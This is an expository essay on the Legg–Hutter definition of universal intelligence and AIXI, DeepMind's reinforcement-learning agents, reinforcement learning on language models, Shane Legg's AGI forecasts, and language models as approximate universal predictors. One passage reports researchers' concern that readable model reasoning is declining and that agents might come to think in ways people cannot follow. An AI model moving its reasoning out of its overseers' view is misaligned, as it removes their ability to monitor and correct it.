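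In 2020, a different DeepMind program, Agent57, became the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. It gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learned which time horizon suited each game. These are practical ways to handle exploration and choose a horizon, which the theory does without added mechanisms.

### Millions of tasks in one world

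The 2021 XLand agents come closer to "a wide range of environments" than any of the game players. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, objects, goals and other players. One task might be to stand near a purple sphere, and another to keep a yellow pyramid away from an opponent. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, made up of about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. The training system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage.

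Unlike DQN and MuZero, a single trained network then had to handle tasks it had not been trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. It had some success on nearly all the tasks that a person could do. It often succeeded by experimenting, for example moving objects around until the result matched the goal.

The team reported the agent's performance on its worst, typical and best tasks instead of combining the results into a weighted sum. This shows whether the agent fails completely on any task. The universal intelligence score can hide such failures when they occur in complicated environments.

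XLand also departs from the 2007 scheme in that each agent received a description of its goal and didn't have to infer it from rewards. XLand has an enormous number of tasks, but they share the same physics, kinds of object and agent body. Tasks such as tying shoelaces or negotiating a rent would be outside the set.

### Is reward enough?

In 2021 Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at DeepMind, published *Reward is enough*, the boldest theoretical statement of this programme. The paper proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its store and deal with rivals, so it needs no separate goals for vision, movement, memory or social skill. The paper extends this argument to language, imitation and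 general intelligence, and suggests that a sufficiently powerful learning agent in a rich enough environment would develop such abilities by itself.

This claim differs from Legg and Hutter's. Their definition doesn't specify which abilities lead to success, while Silver and his colleagues predicted where abilities such as memory come from, and thought a single complex environment might produce all of them. One can accept the definition and reject the prediction, because an engineer might build a high-scoring agent by programming its memory and planning directly, or by training it on human writing.

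A group led by Peter Vamplew replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, in which "scalar" means a single number. They argued that people and animals pursue several things at once, such as food, safety and company, and that adding these together discards information. For example, a delivery robot that learns from one number combining speed with care for its cargo may have to learn again if its owner starts carrying eggs. A robot that had kept separate estimates for speed and care could give care more weight instead. The group also thought that separate objectives would make powerful agents safer.

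If the priorities are fixed, however, a designer can usually combine the objectives into a single number, as Hutter assumed in 2000. Vamplew's argument is therefore better as advice on designing agents than as proof that a reward-maximising agent could not become intelligent.

There are also tasks that can't be expressed by the ordinary kind of reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup themselves, proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also in 2021. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press a different colour in each room. Two policies are right, red in the first room and blue in the second or the reverse, and two are wrong, red in both rooms or blue in both.

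Together, the two right policies press each button in each room once, and so do the two wrong policies. If every press has a fixed reward, the two pairs must have the same total, so the right policies can't both score higher than both wrong ones. They can if the reward also depends on the previous press. Legg and Hutter allowed rewards to depend on the whole history, so this result applies to many practical systems but not to their definition.

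The phrase "sufficiently powerful" is the hardest part of *Reward is enough* to assess. It makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any agent that fails can be dismissed as not powerful enough. The paper also gives no guarantee about how much experience a sufficiently powerful agent would need. This matters because a method that eventually produces intelligence might still be a poor way to build it if it needs too much experience. MuZero, for example, used ten years of experience per game.

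### Other sources of the same programme

Most of the programme clearly originated outside the 2007 paper. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network rewarded for winning, learned to play backgammon at a very high level by playing against itself. Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed much of the theory behind TD-Gammon, and Legg and Veness refer readers to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook for the framework that the definition uses. Silver did his doctorate under Sutton in Alberta. Mnih came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which had done much to revive neural networks.

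Neuroscience contributed less to the early results than the founding vision might suggest. The *Nature* paper compares DQN's reuse of stored experiences to the way the brain appears to replay recent events during rest, and reinforcement learning has roots in research on animal behaviour. But researchers had already used replay in machine learning in the early 1990s, and nothing in AlphaZero depends on a discovery about the brain. Here too it is difficult to tell whether the ideas came from neuroscience or were compared with it later.

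Hassabis's years in the games industry offer a simple explanation for why DeepMind tested its systems on games. Games are also cheap to run, produce a score automatically and allow comparisons with people, so even a company with no interest in universal intelligence would have had good reasons to use them.

### What the formula contributed

The strongest connection is the people who worked on the theory. Veness helped write the AIXI approximation, the AIQ test, the Arcade Learning Environment and the *Nature* paper. Laurent Orseau, who found cases in which AIXI never learns to act well, joined DeepMind, as did Jan Leike and Tor Lattimore, who had both studied under Hutter. Hutter joined too late to influence the early agents. He was a senior research scientist there by the time of his 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but DQN and AlphaZero were already years old.

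These careers show that the company valued people who knew the theory, and the *Nature* citation shows that the Atari team associated its goal with the definition. Legg's influence may also have led DeepMind to insist on one algorithm with the same settings for every game, even though it could have scored higher by tuning the settings for each game. But the Alberta group had similar standards, and Veness belonged to both groups, so the published papers aren't enough to establish who persuaded whom.

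Little evidence supports the stronger claim that the formula guided DeepMind's research strategy. None of the agents described here trained on environments weighted by Kolmogorov complexity. The AIXI approximation had scored highest in the longest AIQ trials, ahead of Q-learning, yet DeepMind had its first success with a descendant of Q-learning. Even if Legg and Hutter had never published their definition, the Atari games, Q-learning and fast neural networks would still have been available in 2013.

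DeepMind also did not adopt the definition as the account of its goal. Hassabis told IBTimes UK in 2015 that one could think of AGI as a process that "automatically converts unstructured information into actionable knowledge". In The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he said that his definition had never changed and that AGI is a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. He suggested testing for it by training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Legg and Hutter's formula would give such a complex task very little weight.

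Legg's own position has also moved towards the human standard, as his work on *Levels of AGI* shows. In September 2026 he became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The older theory still has a place at the company. The 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as an ideal for reasoning about the limits of intelligence, while the company describes its practical goal in terms of what people can do.

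## Which expectations about the form of AGI came true?

The Legg–Hutter formula measures only what an agent does, so it does not by itself imply any particular architecture. People's expectations about the form of AGI came from related research, mainly on AIXI and reinforcement learning, and from what Legg, Hutter and their colleagues wrote or told interviewers.

These expectations differ in how closely they are tied to the formula. A few follow from it, because no agent could score highly without meeting them. For instance, a high-scoring agent has to act and has to cope with environments that nobody prepared it for. Others look natural given the formula's set-up, but an agent could do without them. The rest are forecasts by particular people, and the formula is no worse a definition if they turn out wrong.

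### More than a spectator

Legg and Hutter wrote in their 2007 paper that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", which is the paper's plainest remark about what general AI must be able to do. They were criticizing a test proposed by the mathematician Warren D. Smith, in which an agent receives a stream of problems. The agent answers a problem, sees its score, and can try again before moving on to the next one. Its intelligence is its running total score over time. Legg and Hutter objected that the agent's answers have no effect on the world the problems come from.

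In Legg and Hutter's slide game, an agent that understands the slide perfectly but never climbs it earns 1/16 instead of 1/3. The formula therefore implies that an intelligent system has to act, but not that it has to learn by acting, since someone who had watched a thousand children on the slide could climb it correctly the first time.

Hutter made a similar distinction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. He saw no difference between compressing data, understanding it and predicting it, but he classed designing experiments as decision-making. On that view, a system can fully understand a body of data without acting. It needs to act only to get data that nobody has collected yet.

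Legg proved in his thesis that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence produced by programs of up to *n* bits must itself be about *n* bits long. This is because, for any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and always output the opposite bit, making every prediction wrong.

Legg proved that very general predictors have to be complicated, which counted against the hope that AGI would be one short, elegant algorithm. Today's models are broadly consistent with this result, since the code that trains them is short but the trained network can fill hundreds of gigabytes, nearly all of it derived from data. However, the theorem is about the worst possible sequences, which a useful machine may never have to predict.

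### What Legg forecast

Legg was more specific about architecture outside his papers. In an undated interview reproduced on Fandom's *Scenario*, apparently from before DeepMind, he said he thought recurrent neural networks were ripe for a revolution. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. He was right for several years, as they transformed speech recognition and machine translation in the 2010s. Then in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which compares all the items in a passage directly and keeps no such summary. Nearly all the leading language models have since used it or a close variant.

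Around 2010, Shane Legg expected that many groups would be working on brain-like designs and that the most promising groups would get access to the largest supercomputers. He was roughly right about the supercomputers. The basic units of artificial neural networks were modeled on a simplified picture of the brain, but the transformer did not come from neuroscience.

In June 2011 an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within about five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. By 2020 DeepMind's agents could learn a wide range of games from raw perception, but they were trained separately for each game.

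On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed. The nearest match is DeepMind's Gato, which arrived in 2022, more than two years late and without hearing. A single network played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Gato resembles the theory's versatile agent, but it learned by imitation. Its developers trained it to predict recorded data, including the actions of other agents, most of which had learned by reinforcement.

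Some people were already pursuing general AI through language in 2007. Legg and Hutter's survey of tests describes HAL, a project at the company Artificial Intelligence NV, whose developers regarded communication as the basis of intelligence and wanted HAL to learn to talk the way children do. IBM's Joshua Blue project aimed first at a machine that could pass for a toddler. Neither project resembled a system that starts by training on text from a large part of the public internet, and nothing in Legg's forecasts from these years did either.

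### Six expectations and their outcomes

| Expectation | Where it came from | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals come as reward | Part of the formula, as a way to test agents and not as a forecast | Reward shapes models in training, and users state goals in words |
| Systems learn by acting | Suggested by the formula. In 2007 Legg and Hutter asserted only that success requires acting | Models learn from recorded text first and by acting afterwards |
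| Systems start with little human knowledge | Suggested by AIXI. Silver's team pursued it at DeepMind from 2017 | Models acquire an enormous amount before they act |
| Breadth comes from many environments | Suggested by the formula. Legg named a wide range of games as a milestone in June 2011 | It came mainly from broad text, and developers added environments later |
| Learning never stops | True of AIXI by definition. The formula implies adaptation within each environment | Models adapt during a session, but the trained network usually stays fixed |
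| Systems plan for long-term reward | True of AIXI by definition and suggested by the formula | Training rewards tasks that end, and much of the planning takes place in words |

Developers of language models use both reward and language to convey goals, but at different times. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers. They trained a second network to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

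In that experiment, a model learned through reward to take its goals from written instructions. In ordinary use the model receives no reward, and someone who wants a shorter letter asks for one. This differs from the picture of AGI as a machine that people steer by giving it rewards, but it doesn't count against the formula, which used reward to test agents.

Learning from records went much further than Legg and Hutter's framing suggested. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. During this phase the model only observes, like the spectator in Legg and Hutter's remark.

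GPT-3 learned fluent English solely by predicting text, a year before *Reward is enough* proposed that language could emerge from maximising reward. Silver and his co-authors claimed only that reward would be sufficient, so GPT-3 does not refute them, but it does show that there was a quicker way to produce fluent language.

Human text gives an agent many details about Earth that it would otherwise have to discover one at a time. Describing particular places on Earth takes far more information than describing the laws of physics. On the podcast, Hutter compared this to a library of every possible 500-page book. A short program could print the whole library, so the library contains almost no information, while a selection of its books contains a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games made it look like an advantage that AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, but Go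 has short rules and a perfect simulator.

Legg and Hutter considered detailed human knowledge a distraction. They repeated the criticism that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, demands such a close model of how people think that it tests humanness instead of intelligence. Language models learned to model human thinking early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to adopt a persona. When ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later, every leading model scored below 1% on its unfamiliar games. The 2007 framework would suggest the opposite order, with simple games first and passing as a person much later.

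Models also gained breadth from text. DeepMind trained its XLand agents on millions of tasks, but all of them took place in one simulated world. Training text covers subjects as different as tax law, knitting and Portuguese grammar, though the model only reads about them. Developers have since gone back to building large numbers of environments, such as software projects with automatic tests, to train models to apply what they have read.

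Current systems meet the expectation of continual learning least well. A language model's network normally stays the same after release, so what it picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless other software saves notes. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, models are still limited in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree on whether existing designs can overcome these limits.

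The formula allows for more kinds of learning than the usual picture of AIXI suggests. A model that works out the rules of a game from the text of its session counts as learning even if its weights never change. The agent also starts fresh in each environment, much as a chatbot does in each conversation. Unlike a chatbot's session, though, an environment in the formula can go on forever.

Language models also plan more loosely than AIXI. They do this mostly by writing out possible approaches, trying one, and going back if it fails. Their training usually covers tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a bug, rather than their whole future.

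### The return of reinforcement learning

Until 2024, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar method in detail.

The purest version, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained V3 network. It made a group of attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each correct one gets a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Nobody gave the model worked solutions at this stage. Its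 accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter recommended "dynamic" tests, in which a tester sets a problem, gives feedback and watches how the subject adapts. Such tests are expensive to give to people, and the testers may be biased, but Legg and Hutter thought the tester could be automated when the subject is a machine. DeepSeek's answer-checking program is an automated tester of this kind, used to train models.

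Still, mathematics problems are closer to Smith's test than to the slide game, because an answer to one problem has no effect on the next. Agents that write software fit the 2007 framework better. A coding agent runs a command, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again, so each action changes what it sees next. It can earn its reward when the tests pass.

Pretraining makes this practical. If a problem takes 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each, an agent that picks at random will get all 20 right about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward to learn from. If pretraining has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and a batch of 64 attempts will have a better than even chance of containing a success. DQN faced the same difficulty with the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but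 it had not been pretrained on human writing about keys and ladders.

It is less clear how much ability reinforcement learning adds to what the model has already absorbed. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models choose good approaches they could already produce. A team at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks did lead to solutions the original model never found. Both results may be right, since they come from different amounts of training.

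Experience outside the laboratory has also been mixed. Early in 2025, it seemed possible that much more reinforcement learning would bring a sudden jump in capabilities. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) judged that no jump had come. He used the research group METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in the time they take a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. That length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, which is faster but not dramatically so.

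By October 2026 the complaint had reversed, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters, himself included, had expected too little progress over 18 months. He lists reinforcement learning as one of four causes that kept working, along with pretraining, extra computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. Neither assessment separates the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of the other three.

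### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton think the change has further to go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Models have already been trained on most of the best text, and a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what no person knows. They concede that human data gave AI its breadth, but they think AI lost the ability to discover new knowledge by itself when the field turned away from agents like AlphaZero.

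They expect four changes:

- Agents will live in one long stream of experience, instead of short conversations that leave nothing behind.
- They will act and observe through many channels, including sensors and machines as well as dialogue.
- Their rewards will come from the world. A rater who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether it is good, while someone who eats the cake knows.
- They will plan and reason in ways of their own, without being limited to human patterns of thought.

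The third change need not mean going back to a fixed score. In one example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the system turns this request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. It adjusts the reward if the user is unhappy. The user still states the goal in words, as with today's assistants.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, because a program could check each one. Later work has also relied on automatic checking. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prepared with Claude. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify each step.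 Independent technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, but mathematicians still had to understand the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognised it.

The same report identifies the main limit on their argument, which is that AI can't shorten the time physical experiments take in physics, chemistry or biology. A system can attempt a million proofs overnight, but it would need ten years to find out whether a diet works over ten years. Systems can gain experience quickly only where a computer can supply it, and those are largely the fields in which reinforcement learning has already done well.

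Current models do much of their reasoning in sentences that people can read, which nobody in this record had forecast. Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, value this as a rare chance to observe how an AI reaches its decisions. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their concern that this transparency had declined in GPT-6 Astra. If agents invent better ways to think than human language, as in Silver and Sutton's fourth change, people may no longer be able to follow their reasoning.

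### How much of the framing survived

The order of events gives defenders of the framing a good argument. Imitation produced fluent systems that were unreliable at long problems, and developers then turned to reward and interaction to improve them. R1-Zero gained 55 percentage points without any worked examples. The resulting systems also combine a broad predictor with reward-driven choice, as Hutter did in AIXI.

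The opposing argument is that the generality came largely from human writing rather than from learning by reward. Despite its name, R1-Zero started with a network already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which supplied its language, its general knowledge and most of the reasoning steps it later learned to favour. DeepMind spent most of a decade on agents that learned from reward in games and simulated worlds. None of them could summarise a newspaper article, even though DeepMind had better researchers and more computers than almost anyone.

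The second argument is stronger for the period up to 2024, but the first has become stronger since. The Legg–Hutter framing correctly implied that a general system must act, adapt and learn from results. It did little to suggest that most of the groundwork would be learning from text, or that people would direct the system by talking to it. The formula itself does not favor learning from action over learning from text.

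### Legg's date

Legg's best-known forecast is about when AGI will arrive, and it isn't based on the definition. The formula can't be used to predict a date because it leaves out computing power and gives no human score for a machine to reach.

The forecast came from computing trends. *Lessons from Shane Legg*, a collection of his remarks, traces it to about 2001, when he projected how soon computers would match the brain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that after reading Ray Kurzweil he had concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. This would make it increasingly worthwhile to find algorithms that could use them, and by the 2020s people would be training models on more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. He gave this account after ChatGPT's release, so hindsight may have sharpened his memory. But it describes how language models came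 about much better than anything one could derive from the formula.

Legg's forecast was public by December 2009, when *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with 90% confidence that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He also expected computers capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. That was too early, since Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach this speed on the standard test, did so in 2022. A machine running at that speed with no waste could do all the arithmetic in GPT-3's training in under four days.

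Legg argued that faster computers make AGI easier to design because researchers can search through more candidate programs, and the program they need to find can be less efficient. Genewein's figures suggest that the efficiency of algorithms mattered more than this argument implies. As *Что будет после AGI* reports them, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year over the past decade, while training algorithms became 3 to 6 times more efficient each year. Over ten years, these rates compound to a factor of about 58 for computing power per dollar and at least 59,000 for algorithmic efficiency. But the two are connected, because researchers with more computing power can test more ideas for better algorithms.

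In the June 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still gave 50% by 2028. In September 2026 CNA, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that he was "comfortable" with that estimate. By then he was applying it to "minimal AGI", the lower of his two stages.

Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in both 2011 and September 2026, so he must have become much more optimistic about the next year or two. His 2011 forecast put 40 percentage points of probability between 2018 and 2028, and most of that period had passed without AGI by September 2026. If those points are spread evenly over the period, someone who kept to the 2011 probabilities would have given only about a 9% to 16% chance that AGI would arrive in the time left, depending on whether "by 2028" includes that year.

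After Astra's release, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived. According to 凤凰网科技, Legg replied that he did not think the models yet met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. The publication didn't quote him or say which kind of AGI he meant, though his 50% estimate had been for minimal AGI. Read strictly, "before 2028" left about 13 months, while his earlier "by 2028" could have included all of 2028.

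## Is a language model an approximation of AIXI's predictor?

AIXI combines a predictor, Solomonoff induction, with a planner that chooses actions. Pretraining a large language model also produces a predictor, which Hutter and several colleagues at Google DeepMind argue is a rough approximation of AIXI's. If they are right, the theory describes something important about today's AI, even though it contributed little to creating that AI.

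### Prediction in bits

The argument depends on the fact that predicting data well and compressing it well are the same task. If a predictor gives a symbol probability *p*, storing that symbol takes −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose a predictor gives the three symbols of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as they arrive. Storing the message then takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. With a worse predictor that gave each symbol a probability of 1/8, it would take 9 bits.

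A method called arithmetic coding achieves these lengths. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first symbol a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that came up, divides that share among the possible second symbols, and so on. After the three-symbol message the remaining range is 1/64 wide, and about six binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. Rounding adds only a bit or two, however long the message is. To recover the message, another computer runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions.

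A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding the letter "e" to a file makes the compressed version 2 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/4. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the usual way of training a language model minimises the number of bits needed to compress the training text using the model's predictions, so developers were already training compressors.

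Solomonoff induction is an ideal general-purpose compressor. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, Solomonoff's method needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program does to encode the text, even if the text is a trillion words long. It needs the extra bits because the right program isn't known in advance.

### The Hutter Prize

Legg and Hutter considered compression as a test of intelligence in their 2007 paper. A program that compresses dialogue extremely well must assign high probabilities to the replies people make. A machine fails the Turing test by saying something a person would be unlikely to say, so excellent compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass. But they were unsure whether a strong compressor would become a general AI.

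In 2006 Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which pays anyone who compresses a fixed extract of English Wikipedia into sufficiently fewer bytes than the previous record. He hoped to encourage AI research, since a program can't compress an encyclopedia very well without capturing much of what is in it. The decompression program counts towards the total size, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside it.

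The first extract was 100 million bytes long. Alexander Ratushnyak compressed it to about 17.1 million bytes in 2006 and to 15.3 million in 2017. In 2020 Hutter raised the prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000 and switched to an extract of a billion bytes. By September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll had compressed the new extract to about 111 million bytes, or 11.1% of its original size.

These programs combine the forecasts of many small models. A large language model can't compete, because an entry has to run on a single processor core in about 50 hours and the model's own size would count against it. The prize therefore rewarded better prediction with very little computing power, whereas developers improved language models' predictions largely by using vastly more.

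### How a network comes to hedge its bets

Solomonoff's method keeps a separate weight for every program and updates them all, which a language model does not do. The argument for calling a language model an approximation is based on how training on data from many different sources affects the network.

The coin in Legg's thesis, which was equally likely to be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, shows how this works. Suppose a network trains on 48,000 series of tosses, 16,000 from each kind of coin. All 16,000 double-headed series begin with four heads, and so do about 1,000 of the fair ones. In those 17,000 series, the fifth toss comes up heads about 16,500 times. After four heads, the network therefore saves the most bits by giving heads a probability of 33/34. Legg got the same answer by updating the probability of each coin, but the network doesn't have to be programmed to do that updating.

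A network that predicts as well as possible across many sources must behave as if it weighted each source by how often it occurred in training and how well it fits the current sequence. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out this general result in 2019, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The network behaves this way while its parameters stay fixed, which would explain how a chatbot can pick up an invented code from a few examples in a conversation.

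If the sources were random programs, the starting weights would be those of the universal prior. Internet text comes from many processes, including people arguing, software printing its results and students solving equations. Genewein and colleagues regard training on this text as training on a heavily biased but approximately universal mixture. The mathematics behind the coin example is sound, but it assumes a network large enough to represent the ideal predictor and a training method that finds it, so experiments are needed to show how close a real model comes.

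### Text models on pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained on text could compress other kinds of data. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs and recorded speech into 2,048-byte chunks. The largest model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the compressor.

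| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for files in general | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% |
| PNG, for images | 80.6% | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| FLAC, for audio | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

(The abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech. The 2026 review uses the figures in the table.)

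The small network more than doubled the size of photographs and speech because it had learned only the patterns of Wikipedia text. Chinchilla had also trained on text, but it found enough regularity within each chunk to compress them better than formats designed for images and audio. This is good evidence that large text models learn some general ways of finding patterns. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

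Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. If they count as part of the compressed file, as the Hutter Prize rules require, Chinchilla turns one gigabyte of text into more than 140. It would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of photographs before its total was smaller than PNG's, which reduces images to 58.5% of their original size when it doesn't have to work in chunks. Another method counts the short training program and the extra bits used while the network learns, but not the finished parameters. This is closer to how Solomonoff's method accounts for missing knowledge, but decompressing the file would require training the network again.

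The audio result doesn't extend far beyond speech. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the method with text models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and FLAC compressed the audio better in nearly every case. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC made the files about six times smaller and the language model about four times. The text model did clearly better on SC09, a set of spoken digits. The larger model was often slightly worse than the smaller one. These models were much smaller than Chinchilla, but the results still count against the idea that models trained on text learn patterns in general.

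### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a variant of BF, the language of the AIQ test, and let each one run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing of interest. The team proved that favouring the more interesting ones still gives a universal prior, as long as every program has some chance of being selected. A simple way of doing this gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

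Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, so the team also tested the networks on an easier kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The ideal predictor for this data is context tree weighting, which the Monte-Carlo AIXI agent also used to make its predictions. The largest transformer and the largest recurrent network matched it almost exactly. This is the strongest experimental support for the theory, because the team could compare the networks directly with the ideal predictor.

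The check on random programs was much looser. For each sequence, the team took the length of the program that had printed it, after removing useless instructions. Solomonoff's method never needs many more bits than that and often needs fewer, since other programs may print the same sequence. All the networks needed fewer bits than this length, but that doesn't show how close they came to Solomonoff's method, because the length is only an upper bound on what his method needs.

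Training on random programs also helped transformers a little with 15 other tasks, such as reversing a string. But the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, though the extra length makes no difference to context tree weighting. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

### The theory in *From AGI to ASI*

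*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, is the fullest account of how Legg, Hutter and their colleagues now use universal intelligence. It considers how AI might develop after reaching human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a scale that runs from AGI through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI. An ASI outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people care about. They suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and they expect an ASI to take perhaps a tenth of the time.

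The scale is the universal intelligence score, but they say their use of it "is not literal". They calculate no scores and set no thresholds. They use the formula to support two ideas, that intelligence is a continuum extending far above the human level, and that AIXI will eventually beat any more specialised algorithm as the range of tasks widens towards everything computable. Anyone who finds that range too wide can give more weight to tasks of human interest. Legg and Hutter claimed much more for the formula in 2007, when they offered it as the definition of machine intelligence.

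Their forecasts come from trends in computing instead. They multiply the yearly gains in hardware and algorithms by the growth in hardware spending, about 2.5 times a year, and get a factor of roughly 10 a year, or 10 billion in a decade. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They also describe obstacles, including a possible shortage of high-quality text later this decade. The universal intelligence score doesn't help show which route will work or how soon.

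Comparing a released language model directly with AIXI is unfair, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, while the model is the product of a learning algorithm that has already processed trillions of words. A fair comparison would set AIXI against the untrained network together with its training method, and count all the reward earned from the start of training. Alternatively, one can compare the finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

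This is sensible, and it brings Legg and Hutter's view closer to Chollet's, because learning efficiency now counts. By that standard, language models look less impressive, because they need far more text than a person does to become fluent.

Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as universal compression with limited resources, which improves with scale. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding a planner, though they note that in variants such as Self-AIXI the predictor can do most of the planning. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to reaching ASI this way. But they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say current models are weak at learning after training, very long tasks and robust planning.

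Some proponents of universal AI theory admit that it has not driven modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. The comparison is generous to AIXI. Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate a particular engine's maximum efficiency and then measure how close the engine comes to it, but no one can calculate how far a language model falls short of AIXI.

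### Small errors and rare cases

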